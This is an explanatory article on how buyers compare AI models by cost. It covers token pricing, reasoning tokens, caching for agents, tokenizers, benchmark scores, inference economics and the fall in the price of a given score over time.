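# Choosing AI models by cost per unit of intelligence

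## What a buyer of AI models pays for and compares

The companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sell access to them over the internet and mostly charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Each company offers several models at very different prices. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, for example, the most capable generally available model costs eighty times as much as the cheapest. More expensive models do better on tests, though often by only a few points. A buyer has to decide how much capability is worth paying for, but there is no agreed measure of capability to compare with the price. "Cost per unit of intelligence" is a loose name for the ratios people use instead.

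OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Astra at $8 per million units of text going in and $40 per million coming out, and Sol at $2 and $10, so Astra costs four times as much. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines each model's results on a set of tests into one score, its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Sol a score of 57. Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor, which also scored 57, so Astra's score is about 62.

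Astra therefore costs four times as much as the other model and scores five points, or about 9%, higher. These numbers don't show whether Astra is worth the extra money. The five points might mean that Astra can build a sound financial model where the other can't, or they might come largely from physics problems that the buyer will never pose.

### Tokens and list prices

AI models read and write text in tokens, and suppliers bill by the token. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. The list price is the published price per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions and attached documents. Output tokens are what the model writes, and they cost five times as much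 as input tokens on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models. Reading that research paper costs a dollar on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, and 25 cents on Claude Sonnet 5.5, two steps down. The customer is paying for inference, which is running a finished model to produce an answer. Training the model is a separate expense that the supplier has already paid.

Much of the output a customer pays for may be text they never see. Current models work through hard problems in writing before they answer, and the tokens they produce in doing so are called reasoning tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single output price for "response and reasoning". If Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's stronger models, writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a two-line reply, the customer pays about 20 cents, nearly all of it for the reasoning. Two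 models with identical list prices can therefore cost quite different amounts for the same question, because one writes more reasoning tokens.

Suppliers also discount cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. Suppose someone sends the research paper to Fable 5.2 and then asks several questions about it. Sending the paper as plain input costs $1. Storing it for five minutes raises that to $1.25 for the first question, but each later question within that time costs only 2.5 cents for the paper. For work that reuses the same material many times, the cached rate can matter more than the headline rate. When OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, it cut the list price by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%.

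What a buyer pays can also differ from the list price. Anthropic halves the price for batches of work that can wait, doubles it for a faster version of Fable 5.2, and adds 10% to keep processing in the United States. Web searches cost another $10 per thousand. Some prices are also temporary. Google Cloud sold Gemini 4 Carbon at an effective $2 and $10 until the end of November 2026 and has charged $4 and $20 since 1 December, so price comparisons made in November now understate the model's price by half.

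### Tiers, effort settings and open weights

Suppliers arrange their models in tiers. The lowest tier in Anthropic's current range is Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Above it are Sonnet 5.5 ($2 and $10), Opus 5.5 ($4 and $20) and Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40). Each step above Sonnet doubles the price, but Sonnet costs twenty times as much as Haiku. That gap narrows for requests longer than 100,000 tokens, for which Haiku's price rises fivefold. Anthropic recommends Haiku for simple, high-volume work, such as sorting messages or extracting data from documents.

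OpenAI's tiers, from top to bottom, are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol was the flagship in July 2026, but OpenAI added Astra above it in September. A buyer who chose Sol that summer because it was the top tier, and has since only updated to newer versions of Sol, now has the second tier.

Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest a model below their top one for everyday work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday use.

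Within a single model there is a further choice. An effort setting makes the same model reason for longer or shorter, and since reasoning tokens cost money, it works as a second price control. The measurements in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* cover all five settings of that model, whose list price is the same at every one:

| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens over the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
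|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points for about 77% more output, while raising it from high to max adds only two points and more than doubles the output. The model scores 57 at max but 52 at medium, which is the default, so a customer who reads about the higher score has to change the setting to get it. The fourteen-point spread between the lowest and highest settings is nearly three times the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so a comparison of two models that leaves out their effort settings may mostly reflect the difference in settings.

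Effort settings let the tiers overlap, which can make a middle tier poor value. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) charted the July range at its various settings. At every setting of Terra, the middle model, some setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. Terra was therefore off the price-performance frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on price or performance while at least matching them on the other.

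The models discussed so far run only on terms that their developers set. Other developers publish their models' files, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models, though some licences restrict commercial use. Most buyers lack the hardware and rent the model from one of several competing hosts, so they still have to compare prices. Artificial Analysis tracks the hosts of one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and compares their prices, their speeds and how much of the model's original accuracy each preserves. A host can lose accuracy through its choice of settings or by storing the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The cheapest host may therefore offer a slightly worse version of the model.

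### Flat plans and metered bills

Individuals and many companies first used these models through subscriptions, which charge a fixed fee and limit use. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in plans for individuals, teams and large organisations. Within the limit, another request to the best model adds nothing to the bill, so subscribers have little reason to ask whether a cheaper model would have been good enough. Metered billing charges for every token, so buyers have a reason to ask this with each request.

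The question of cost came up for far more people in 2026, partly because of agents. An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results before it decides what to do next. At each step, the model usually has to read the record of everything so far. If a job takes twenty steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the finished record is only 40,000 tokens long, but the model has read 420,000 tokens of input because it rereads the earlier steps each time. Caching makes most of this rereading cheap, but not free. Many jobs could take more than twenty steps, and Artificial Analysis allows an agent up to 500 in one of its tests of office work. Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026) estimates that coding agents use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as chat. Morph sells to people who build such agents, so it has an interest in the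 estimate, which is best treated as a rough guide.

OpenAI now lists per-token rates for models used in ChatGPT, in place of its earlier ChatGPT rates. It charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Pro, the ChatGPT name for GPT-6 Astra, and developers who build their own software on the model pay the same. On these terms, a heavy user's bill grows with every long-running job.

### Scores without a unit

Buyers also compare models on capability, which they judge using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which a tester gives to every model under the same conditions. A composite index combines several benchmarks into one figure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the firm's Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine tests that cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm considers the index the most useful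 summary of its kind, but warns that it may not apply directly to every use.

Unlike dollars, index points are not a uniform unit. They don't add up as lengths do, so two models that score 31 are not equivalent to one that scores 62. There is also no reason to think that going from 43 to 44 takes the same amount of ability as going from 61 to 62. Percentages are no more reliable. A rise from 57 to 62 is a 9% increase in the score, but it is also a 12% reduction in the gap to 100. Both figures are correct, so a seller can quote the more flattering one.

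The index's scale is partly a convention. One of the nine tests gives each model a rating like those used for chess players, based largely on comparisons between the work of two models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 to fit it into the index. If it divided by 1,000 instead, gaps between models on that test would count twice as much in the final score, even though the models' abilities would be the same.

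Scores also change when the tests are revised. At the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind GPT-6 Astra. By November, on a revised set of tests, the two models were two points apart, at 55 and 57. Rounding could account for some of that change, but not for the increase in the cost of testing. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged $3.26 per task in September and $6.24 on the new set, with no change in its list price.

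A more serious problem is that the ranking of two models depends on the work. In the comparison that Anthropic published, Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on a test of software engineering but loses to it by 51.4% to 53.9% on a test of business workflows. Similarly, for OpenAI's two models, Artificial Analysis gives Astra 79 and Sol 78 on a trial benchmark of robot control, so a customer with that sort of work would pay four times the token price for one more point. Even that one-point difference is hard to interpret, because Artificial Analysis says the leading models can already do most of the tasks, and harder tasks might show a larger gap.

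With no unit to divide by, buyers use stand-ins. The most common is the price of a token, and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argued against relying on it in OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026). A model with cheap tokens may need more attempts or more checking by staff, Friar wrote, while a model with expensive ones may finish the job in one pass. OpenAI gains when customers look past the price of its dearest tokens, but the point is sound whoever makes it. Four measures are in use:

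- Price per token is the list price itself or a blend of list prices, such as the $7.70 per million that Artificial Analysis gives for GPT-6 Astra on an assumed mix of seven parts cached input, two parts fresh input and one part output.
- Index points per dollar is a model's composite score divided by some measure of its price.
- Cost per task is what one attempt at a task costs in model fees, with all tokens and tool charges counted.
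- Cost per correct result, which the research literature calls "cost-of-pass", is the expected spending needed to get one result that meets the buyer's quality bar.

List price and cost per task can give different comparisons even for two models with the same score. GPT-6.2 Sol and the older GPT-6 Astra both score 57, but Sol costs 20% as much as Astra by list price and about 15% as much by cost per task. Cost per task also reflects how many tokens each model uses and how much of its input is billed at the cached rate, where Sol has the larger discount.

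## Working out what a task costs on each model

The model fees for one attempt at a task are token counts multiplied by prices, plus any charges for tools:

> cost = (fresh input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (reasoning and answer tokens × output price) + tool fees

Suppose someone sends Claude Fable 5.2 a 2,000-token question, along with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions that are already in the supplier's cache. The model runs one web search, writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and gives a 500-token answer. The question costs 1.6 cents, the instructions 0.2 cents, the search 1 cent, and the reasoning and answer together 14 cents, for a total of 16.8 cents. If the question can wait for a batch run, the reasoning and answer cost 7 cents instead of 14. A job that takes several calls costs the sum of those calls, including any that fail.

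### Reading the usage record

The prices are public, so most of the work is finding the token counts. Suppliers return a usage record with each answer, giving the input and output token counts for that call. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, collected such records for about 99,000 queries on each of eight models while building a router, a program that picks a model for each request. The output count in their records already includes reasoning tokens, which are also listed separately. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 272 output tokens per query, including 206 reasoning tokens. Adding the two figures would count the reasoning tokens twice and calculate the cost from 478 output tokens instead of 272.

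Tool fees are easy to overlook on a cheap model. If Claude Haiku 5.5 reads 5,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the tokens cost a tenth of a cent. One web search during that call costs ten times as much as the tokens.

The result is worth checking against the actual bill. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) calculated the cost of 360 calls from usage records, and the totals matched the suppliers' account pages to the cent. If a calculated cost doesn't match the bill, the calculation has probably missed a charge, such as the fee for storing text in the cache.

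### The same text in different tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers. People often estimate that a token is four characters or three-quarters of a word. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) warns against treating such rules as exact, because token counts vary with the tokenizer and the kind of text. The same page can therefore cost different amounts to process on two models with the same price per token.

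Differences in token counts can change which model is cheaper. Agarwal and colleagues found that Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, needed about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's models for the same prompts. Its input price was the same as GPT-5-nano's and its output price was less than half, but it cost about $340 per million queries, compared with $270 for GPT-5-nano. It also produced slightly more output, but input made up 86% of its cost.

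A supplier can also change what a task costs by changing the tokenizer, even if the list price stays the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of the current Opus 5.5, and estimated that the same input would take up to 35% more tokens. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, measured the effect on more than a million requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers' models. OpenRouter keeps its own token count, based on the number of characters, which the new tokenizer didn't affect. Summerville compared Anthropic's count with it before and after customers switched, and found that the new tokenizer produced 32% to 45% more tokens. For prompts of more than 2,000 tokens, costs rose by only 12% to 27%, partly because many of the extra tokens were cached input, which is billed at a 90% discount. For shorter prompts, costs fell by 1.6%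 because the new model's answers were 62% shorter.

Buyers who work in languages other than English have more to gain from checking. Tokenizers learn mostly from English text and tend to split other languages into more pieces, so speakers of those languages pay more for the same request and wait longer for the answer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) explains this effect for the languages of India, and *The African Language Tax* (2026) separates it from the price per token. For languages in the Ethiopic script, a text takes 7.36 times as many tokens as in English on one OpenAI tokenizer, and 2.47 times as many on that of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma 4's input also costs $0.39 per million tokens in that comparison, against $2.50 for the OpenAI model. The same input text is therefore about 19 times cheaper on Gemma 4, although the list price per token is only 6.4 times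 lower.

The cost of a task also depends slightly on chance, because the same word can usually be split into tokens in several ways and models don't always generate the shortest version. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) reports that two customers can send the same prompt to the same model, receive identical text and pay different amounts. This happens mostly when the output isn't in English.

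### When the model with cheaper tokens costs more

Models differ far more in how many reasoning tokens they use than in how many tokens their tokenizers count for the same text. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the actual costs of eight models on the same work with their list prices. In the May 2026 revision, which covers 12 sets of tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of pairwise comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks.

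The March version used nine sets of tasks, with nearly 12,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. Chen and colleagues defined a model's list price as the sum of its input and output prices. Eight models make 28 pairs, so the nine sets gave 252 comparisons. In 55 of them (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to use. The revision added agent tasks, where one model may take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. That probably explains some of the rise in that share to 32%, though the list of models also changed.

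One of their mathematics problems shows how a reversal happens. It asks for the chance that someone who has won a prize in a lottery has won the grand prize. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both answered correctly, by much the same method:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| Total output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Output price per million | $14 | $3 |
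| Cost of output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini 3 Flash's tokens cost about a fifth as much, but it used 12 times as many. (The paper's text gives GPT-5.2 562 reasoning tokens, which is the length of its answer. The figures in the table are from the paper's own breakdown, which adds up.)

To test whether reasoning generally explained the mismatch between list prices and costs, the researchers recalculated every cost as if reasoning tokens were free. The rank correlation between list price and cost, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. The average number of pairs in which the model with the lower list price cost more fell from 6.1 to 1.8 per set of tasks.

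However, the 21.8% depends heavily on which models are compared. In the costs published with the March version, 25 of the 55 reversals involve Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning while the other seven models reasoned. These include the most extreme reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Another 16 reversals come from two pairs of models with nearly equal list prices ($3.50 against $3.60 and $14 against $15.75), and a buyer would hardly have relied on such small differences. Excluding Haiku and those two pairs leaves 171 comparisons, of which 14, or about 8%, are reversals. Twelve of the 14 involve one of Google's two models.

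When both models reason and one has a list price at least 50% higher, that model usually costs more to use. List prices are a much poorer guide to how much more. Claude Opus 4.6's list price was nearly nine times Gemini 3 Flash's, but Opus cost only 19% more over all nine sets of tasks. In the exceptions, the model with the lower list price can cost far more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 and Opus 4.6 cost $41, although Opus's list price was twice as high.

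The cost ratio between two models also changes with the task. Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro but about a quarter as much on SimpleQA, so a correction factor taken from one task can be badly wrong for another. A model with a low price per token may also use many more tokens. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a pilot for an experiment with a graduate economics exam in which Claude Opus models, which have a high price per token, answered in about 700 tokens, while the low-priced Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent took more than 10,000.

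Testers have begun to publish token counts alongside scores, as Artificial Analysis does for its index, so a buyer can roughly estimate a task's cost before running anything. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* calls token efficiency a critical metric, partly because an open-weight model that is cheap to host can lose that advantage if it uses more tokens on the same problem. However, published counts come from the tester's tasks rather than the buyer's, and they are hard to compare across models because each model can split the same text into a different number of tokens.

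### What reasoning costs and what more of it adds

When a model answers hard questions one at a time, nearly all the money goes on reasoning. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) gathered 151 results for models on seven benchmarks and calculated the share of each reasoning model's cost that went on reasoning tokens. The median was 94.7%. All three work at Lenovo, which sells servers and would gain if companies ran models on their own machines. This conflict of interest matters more for their cost comparisons between owned and rented hardware than for the median, because most of the token counts came from Artificial Analysis.

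In other kinds of work, input can make up most of the cost. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models on tool calls, which are short structured commands to other programs, such as an order to buy shares. Most of the models took in about 3,000 tokens per query and produced fewer than 300. Before any caching discount, input made up between 58% and 86% of the cost for seven of the eight. Buyers with this kind of work should compare input prices and tokenizers first. The output price matters most for hard questions with short prompts.

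Wani and colleagues also looked at what happens when the same model reasons for longer. Their efficiency scores divide the change in accuracy by the growth in tokens, so the growth can be worked back from them, approximately:

| Model | Benchmark | Effort setting | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond (science) | High to extra high | +0.3 | 1.7 times |
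| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | High to extra high | +1.3 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | 5.9 times |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | 3.3 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond (science) | High to max | −1.7 | 2.7 times |
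| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | High to max | +2.4 | 1.6 times |

No gain is larger than 2.4 points, and GPT-5.2 wrote nearly six times as much to gain 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro. The two falls in accuracy are weaker evidence. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points amounts to three or four questions and could be chance. But Zhou (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also found that stopping at a moderate amount of reasoning could save much computation at comparable accuracy.

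Wani and colleagues found that a task's type was a better predictor than its difficulty of how much reasoning would help. Reasoning helped most on tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as competition mathematics and programming, and least on tasks that mainly require recalling a fact. A model that doesn't know a fact can't reliably recover it by thinking for longer, so a buyer who turns up the effort setting for a hard recall task may be paying more for very little improvement.

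### Why agents need caching

An agent's bill can grow much faster than the number of steps in its job, because the model keeps no memory between calls and has to reread the whole record at every step. The 20-step job in the earlier example used 420,000 input tokens. A 40-step job would use 1.64 million, nearly four times as many.

Caching removes most of that growth. At Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens ($8 for fresh input, $10 for storing new text in the cache and 20 cents for reading it again), the input for such a job costs:

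| Steps | Tokens read | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 420,000 | $3.36 | $0.48 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $13.12 | $1.11 |
| 80 | 6,480,000 | $51.84 | $2.86 |

A cost comparison based only on the fresh input price can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more for agent work, and the error grows with the length of the job. The cached price also varies between suppliers. Agarwal and colleagues found that OpenAI discounted cached input by 90% and one host of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 discounted it by 83%, while the Qwen-3.5-9B hosts they considered published no cached price. When they applied these discounts to a set of multi-turn conversations, the calculated cost fell by 65%, from 1.15 to 0.41 cents per turn.

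The amount customers actually pay per token also depends on how they use the model. In Summerville's data, customers of Claude Opus 4.6 paid an average of $14.60 per million tokens on prompts of under 2,000 tokens and $1.29 on prompts of more than 128,000, by OpenRouter's count. The list price was the same for both groups. Requests with short prompts rarely used the cache, and answers made up a larger share of their tokens.

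The savings depend on how the agent's program is written. A supplier can reuse cached text only if the new request goes to the same model and begins with exactly the same text. A program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions changes the beginning at every step and gets no discount. Delays can also lose the discount, because Anthropic's basic cache lasts five minutes. If the agent in the example waits longer than that before its 20th step, perhaps for a person to approve something, the supplier has to process and store the whole record again, and the input for that step costs 40 cents instead of 3.

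Reasoning can also increase the amount of input a model reads. When the supplier hides a model's reasoning, the customer pays for it once and it doesn't necessarily lengthen the record. But Wani and colleagues point out that some programs keep reasoning or long intermediate results in the record, and the model then reads them again at every later step. A thousand tokens kept from the first step of a 20-step job add 19,000 tokens of input by the end. This extra input costs very little at the cached rate, but without caching it costs about 15 cents on Fable 5.2, nearly four times what the tokens cost to write.

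### Running a sample of real tasks

The formula gives the cost of a task that has already run. Predicting the cost of the next one is harder because the amount a model reasons varies between runs, even on the same problem. Chen and colleagues gave three models 60 mathematics problems, six times each. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and in the worst case it used 9.7 times as many. They also tried to predict a query's cost from the length of its prompt, but this was barely more accurate than guessing the model's average every time. Matching each query with similar earlier ones reduced the error by 23%, but it was still large for the models that reason most.

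Moon found even wider variation on one of 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. Five identical requests to Claude Sonnet 5 cost between less than a tenth of a cent and 39 cents. The cheap attempts gave wrong answers, and the expensive one was correct. Over all 30 problems, at default settings, the costs per call were:

| Model | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Costliest call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
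| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.8 cents | 2.3 cents | 5.1 cents | 8.9 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.1 cents | 7.0 cents | 24.4 cents | 53.3 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.5 cents | 21.6 cents | 72.7 cents | $1.99 |

For Fable 5, the mean cost per call is twice the median, and one call out of 30 accounts for 31% of the total cost. Someone who multiplied the cost of a few typical questions by the expected volume would probably have budgeted about half of the actual cost.

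To estimate what a task costs on each candidate model, an organisation can run a random sample of real tasks from its own records on each one. The sample should be random because people who choose examples by hand tend to leave out the long, messy ones that cost the most. Thirty tasks are too few for a budget. With 30 problems, Moon could only narrow Fable 5's mean cost to between 11 and 37 cents. Halving that range would take roughly four times as many tasks. Adding new tasks helps more than rerunning old ones, because much of the variation in cost is between tasks.

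The test should use the same program and settings as the real work. In some of Agarwal and colleagues' tests, the testing program required a tool call in every request. Seven of the eight models therefore kept making billed tool calls until they reached the limit of 21, and one of them repeatedly used a command that prints text just to report its answer. Testers should also record the effort setting, because defaults differ. In July 2026, a request that left it out ran at medium on GPT-5.6 Terra and, according to Anthropic's documentation, at high on Claude Sonnet 5.

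Even then, a small difference in measured cost may not be real. Moon sent Sonnet 5 the same problems with the setting left out and with it explicitly set to high, which should have been equivalent. The explicit version cost 15% more per call. Moon always queued that version first, so the order or a short-term change in the service may have caused the gap. A 15% difference between two models in a test of this size is a poor reason to choose one of them.

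Three figures from the sample are worth recording for each model:

- The mean cost per task, multiplied by the number of tasks expected in a month, gives the budget.
- The spread, such as the standard deviation or the range that covers the middle 80% of tasks, shows how far a small batch might stray from that budget.
- The costliest tenth of tasks, with its share of the total, shows where savings are likely to be. If a tenth of the tasks takes half the money, finding out what those tasks have in common will probably save more than negotiating a discount on the rest.

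Failed attempts stay in the sample at full cost because the supplier charges for their tokens too. Measuring costs this way can be inexpensive for short tasks. Moon's whole study cost $33, including the trial runs.

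## What sets the price of a model and how fast prices fall

Running a model takes time on specialised chips, and that time is the main cost of producing a token. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculated this cost from the designs of well-known models and of Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming that the chip rents for $2 an hour. Nvidia has since released newer chips and rents change, so the proportions in the examples below matter more than the dollar amounts.

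### Why sharing a chip makes tokens cheap

A model consists mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that it acquired in training. To write one token, a chip has to read those numbers from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each. It does both at once, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. For short texts and a model that fits on one chip, Erdil's formula is:

> time per token = the larger of (parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

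"Users" here means the number of requests the chip processes together, which engineers call the batch size. It affects only the arithmetic, because the chip can read each parameter once for the whole batch. Each token's share of the chip's time is the time per token divided by the number of users.

Suppose a model has 33 billion parameters of one byte each. An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so one pass through the model takes a hundredth of a second:

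| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $5.56 |
| 10 | 100 | 56 cents |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 cents |
| 300 | 100 | 1.9 cents |
| 600 | 50 | 1.8 cents |

When a model serves 100 users at once, each token costs a hundredth of what it costs with one user, and no one waits longer for an answer. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. Adding more users after that slows everyone down and saves almost nothing.

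Measured savings are smaller than the formula implies. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia's A800 chips in which going from 8 users to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, instead of the factor of 6 the formula gives.

A supplier with plenty of customers can keep its chips fully used. An organisation that rents a chip to run an open-weight model for its own staff often can't, and it pays for the idle hours too. If ten people at a time use the chip for six hours a day, the model in the table costs $2.22 per million tokens, about 120 times as much as on a fully used chip.

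### Size, speed and long texts

Larger models need more reading from memory and more arithmetic for each token. Many developers reduce the arithmetic with mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into parts and uses only a few of them per token. This reduces reading by less, because tokens from different users in a batch need different parts. If each token uses one of 16 parts, a batch of 32 users needs about 87% of the parts on average. These models therefore need large batches to be cheap to run.

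Erdil's full calculation also counts the time that chips spend exchanging data. It gives these estimates for efficient ways of running four older models:

| Model | Chips | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 |
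| GPT-4 | 100 | 213 | 61 | $4.53 |

The numbers in the Llama names are billions of parameters. The GPT-4 estimate relies on an unofficial description of that model's design.

Speed also costs money. To answer one user faster, a supplier splits the model across more chips so that each chip has less of it to read. But the chips have to exchange results many times for every token, and these exchanges take longer as chips are added. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B could reach at most 122 tokens a second, twice the speed in the table, with 48 chips serving a single user. Those chips cost $96 an hour and would write about 440,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost nearly $220. But a supplier that accepts slightly less speed can share the chips among many users, which may be how Anthropic can sell its faster version of Fable 5.2 for only twice the normal price.

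Software can lower these costs. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token. Storing parameters at lower precision also helps, because the chip has fewer bytes to read. Llama 3 70B costs 70 cents per million tokens with 16 bits per parameter, 37 cents with 8 and 23 cents with 4. Hosts of open-weight models therefore have a strong reason to lower the precision, even if the model loses some accuracy.

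Sharing a chip among users saves much less when texts are long. The model keeps intermediate results for every token in the conversation and rereads them for each new token it writes. Every user has a different conversation, so the chip can't share this reading among users. Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model, keeps about 360,000 bytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 billion bytes to write one more token, which adds about $6 per million output tokens however many users share the chip. DeepSeek-V3 keeps only a sixth as much per token. These costs may be part of the reason Claude Haiku 5.5's price rises fivefold for requests of more than 100,000 tokens.

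Input costs less than output because a chip can process many input tokens at once but has to write output tokens one at a time. Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output for short texts. OpenAI and Anthropic currently charge a fifth as much for input as for output.

### From cost to price

Competition keeps the prices of open-weight models fairly close to these costs, since any host can offer the same model. Using 2024 prices, Erdil found that leading hosts of two Llama models charged less than twice the estimated cost of renting the chips. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison for a closed model because they don't know its size. A closed model's price also has to cover training and research, and there may be no equally good rival to hold the price down.

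Suppliers have recently cut prices much more on their cheapest models than on their most expensive ones. *Commodifying thinking* lists Claude Fable at an earlier price of $50 per million output tokens, ten times the price of Haiku 4.5. Fable 5.2 now costs $40 and Haiku 5.5 costs 50 cents, so Anthropic has cut its price by 20% at the top of its range and 90% at the bottom. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its lowest tier, by 80% in July 2026. Prices can also rise. Gemini 4 Carbon's went up this month when Google Cloud's temporary rate ended.

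Some critics expect larger price rises. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), a blog post, compares AI companies to drug dealers who give away the first dose and charge more once the customer is hooked. Without figures for the margin on each model, it is hard to tell how heavily today's prices are subsidized. A subsidy exaggerates the fall in prices only if it has grown as a share of costs. If a company has always charged half of its costs, its prices have fallen by the same percentage as its costs.

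Open-weight models limit how far a supplier could raise prices, because customers could move to hosts that charge little more than they pay to rent chips. But chip rents could rise too. In a November 2026 overview listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI says that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. It also reports in that list that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

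### How fast the price of a given score falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used by the lowest list prices they could find in archived web pages. They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

> log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × date

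The score enters as the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The coefficient c shows how fast the cost changes over time for models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost:

| Benchmark | Observations | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
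| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 42 | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 13 | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The result for SWE-bench Verified is very weak. Its 13 observations are compatible with any annual change in cost from a rise of nearly half to a 32-fold fall, so they don't establish that coding of a given quality became cheaper.

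Prices fall less when models that are poor value are included: by a factor of 3.8 for science, 7.0 for mathematics and 1.6 for software engineering. Buyers who compare models carefully can expect price falls closer to those in the table than buyers who choose by brand can.

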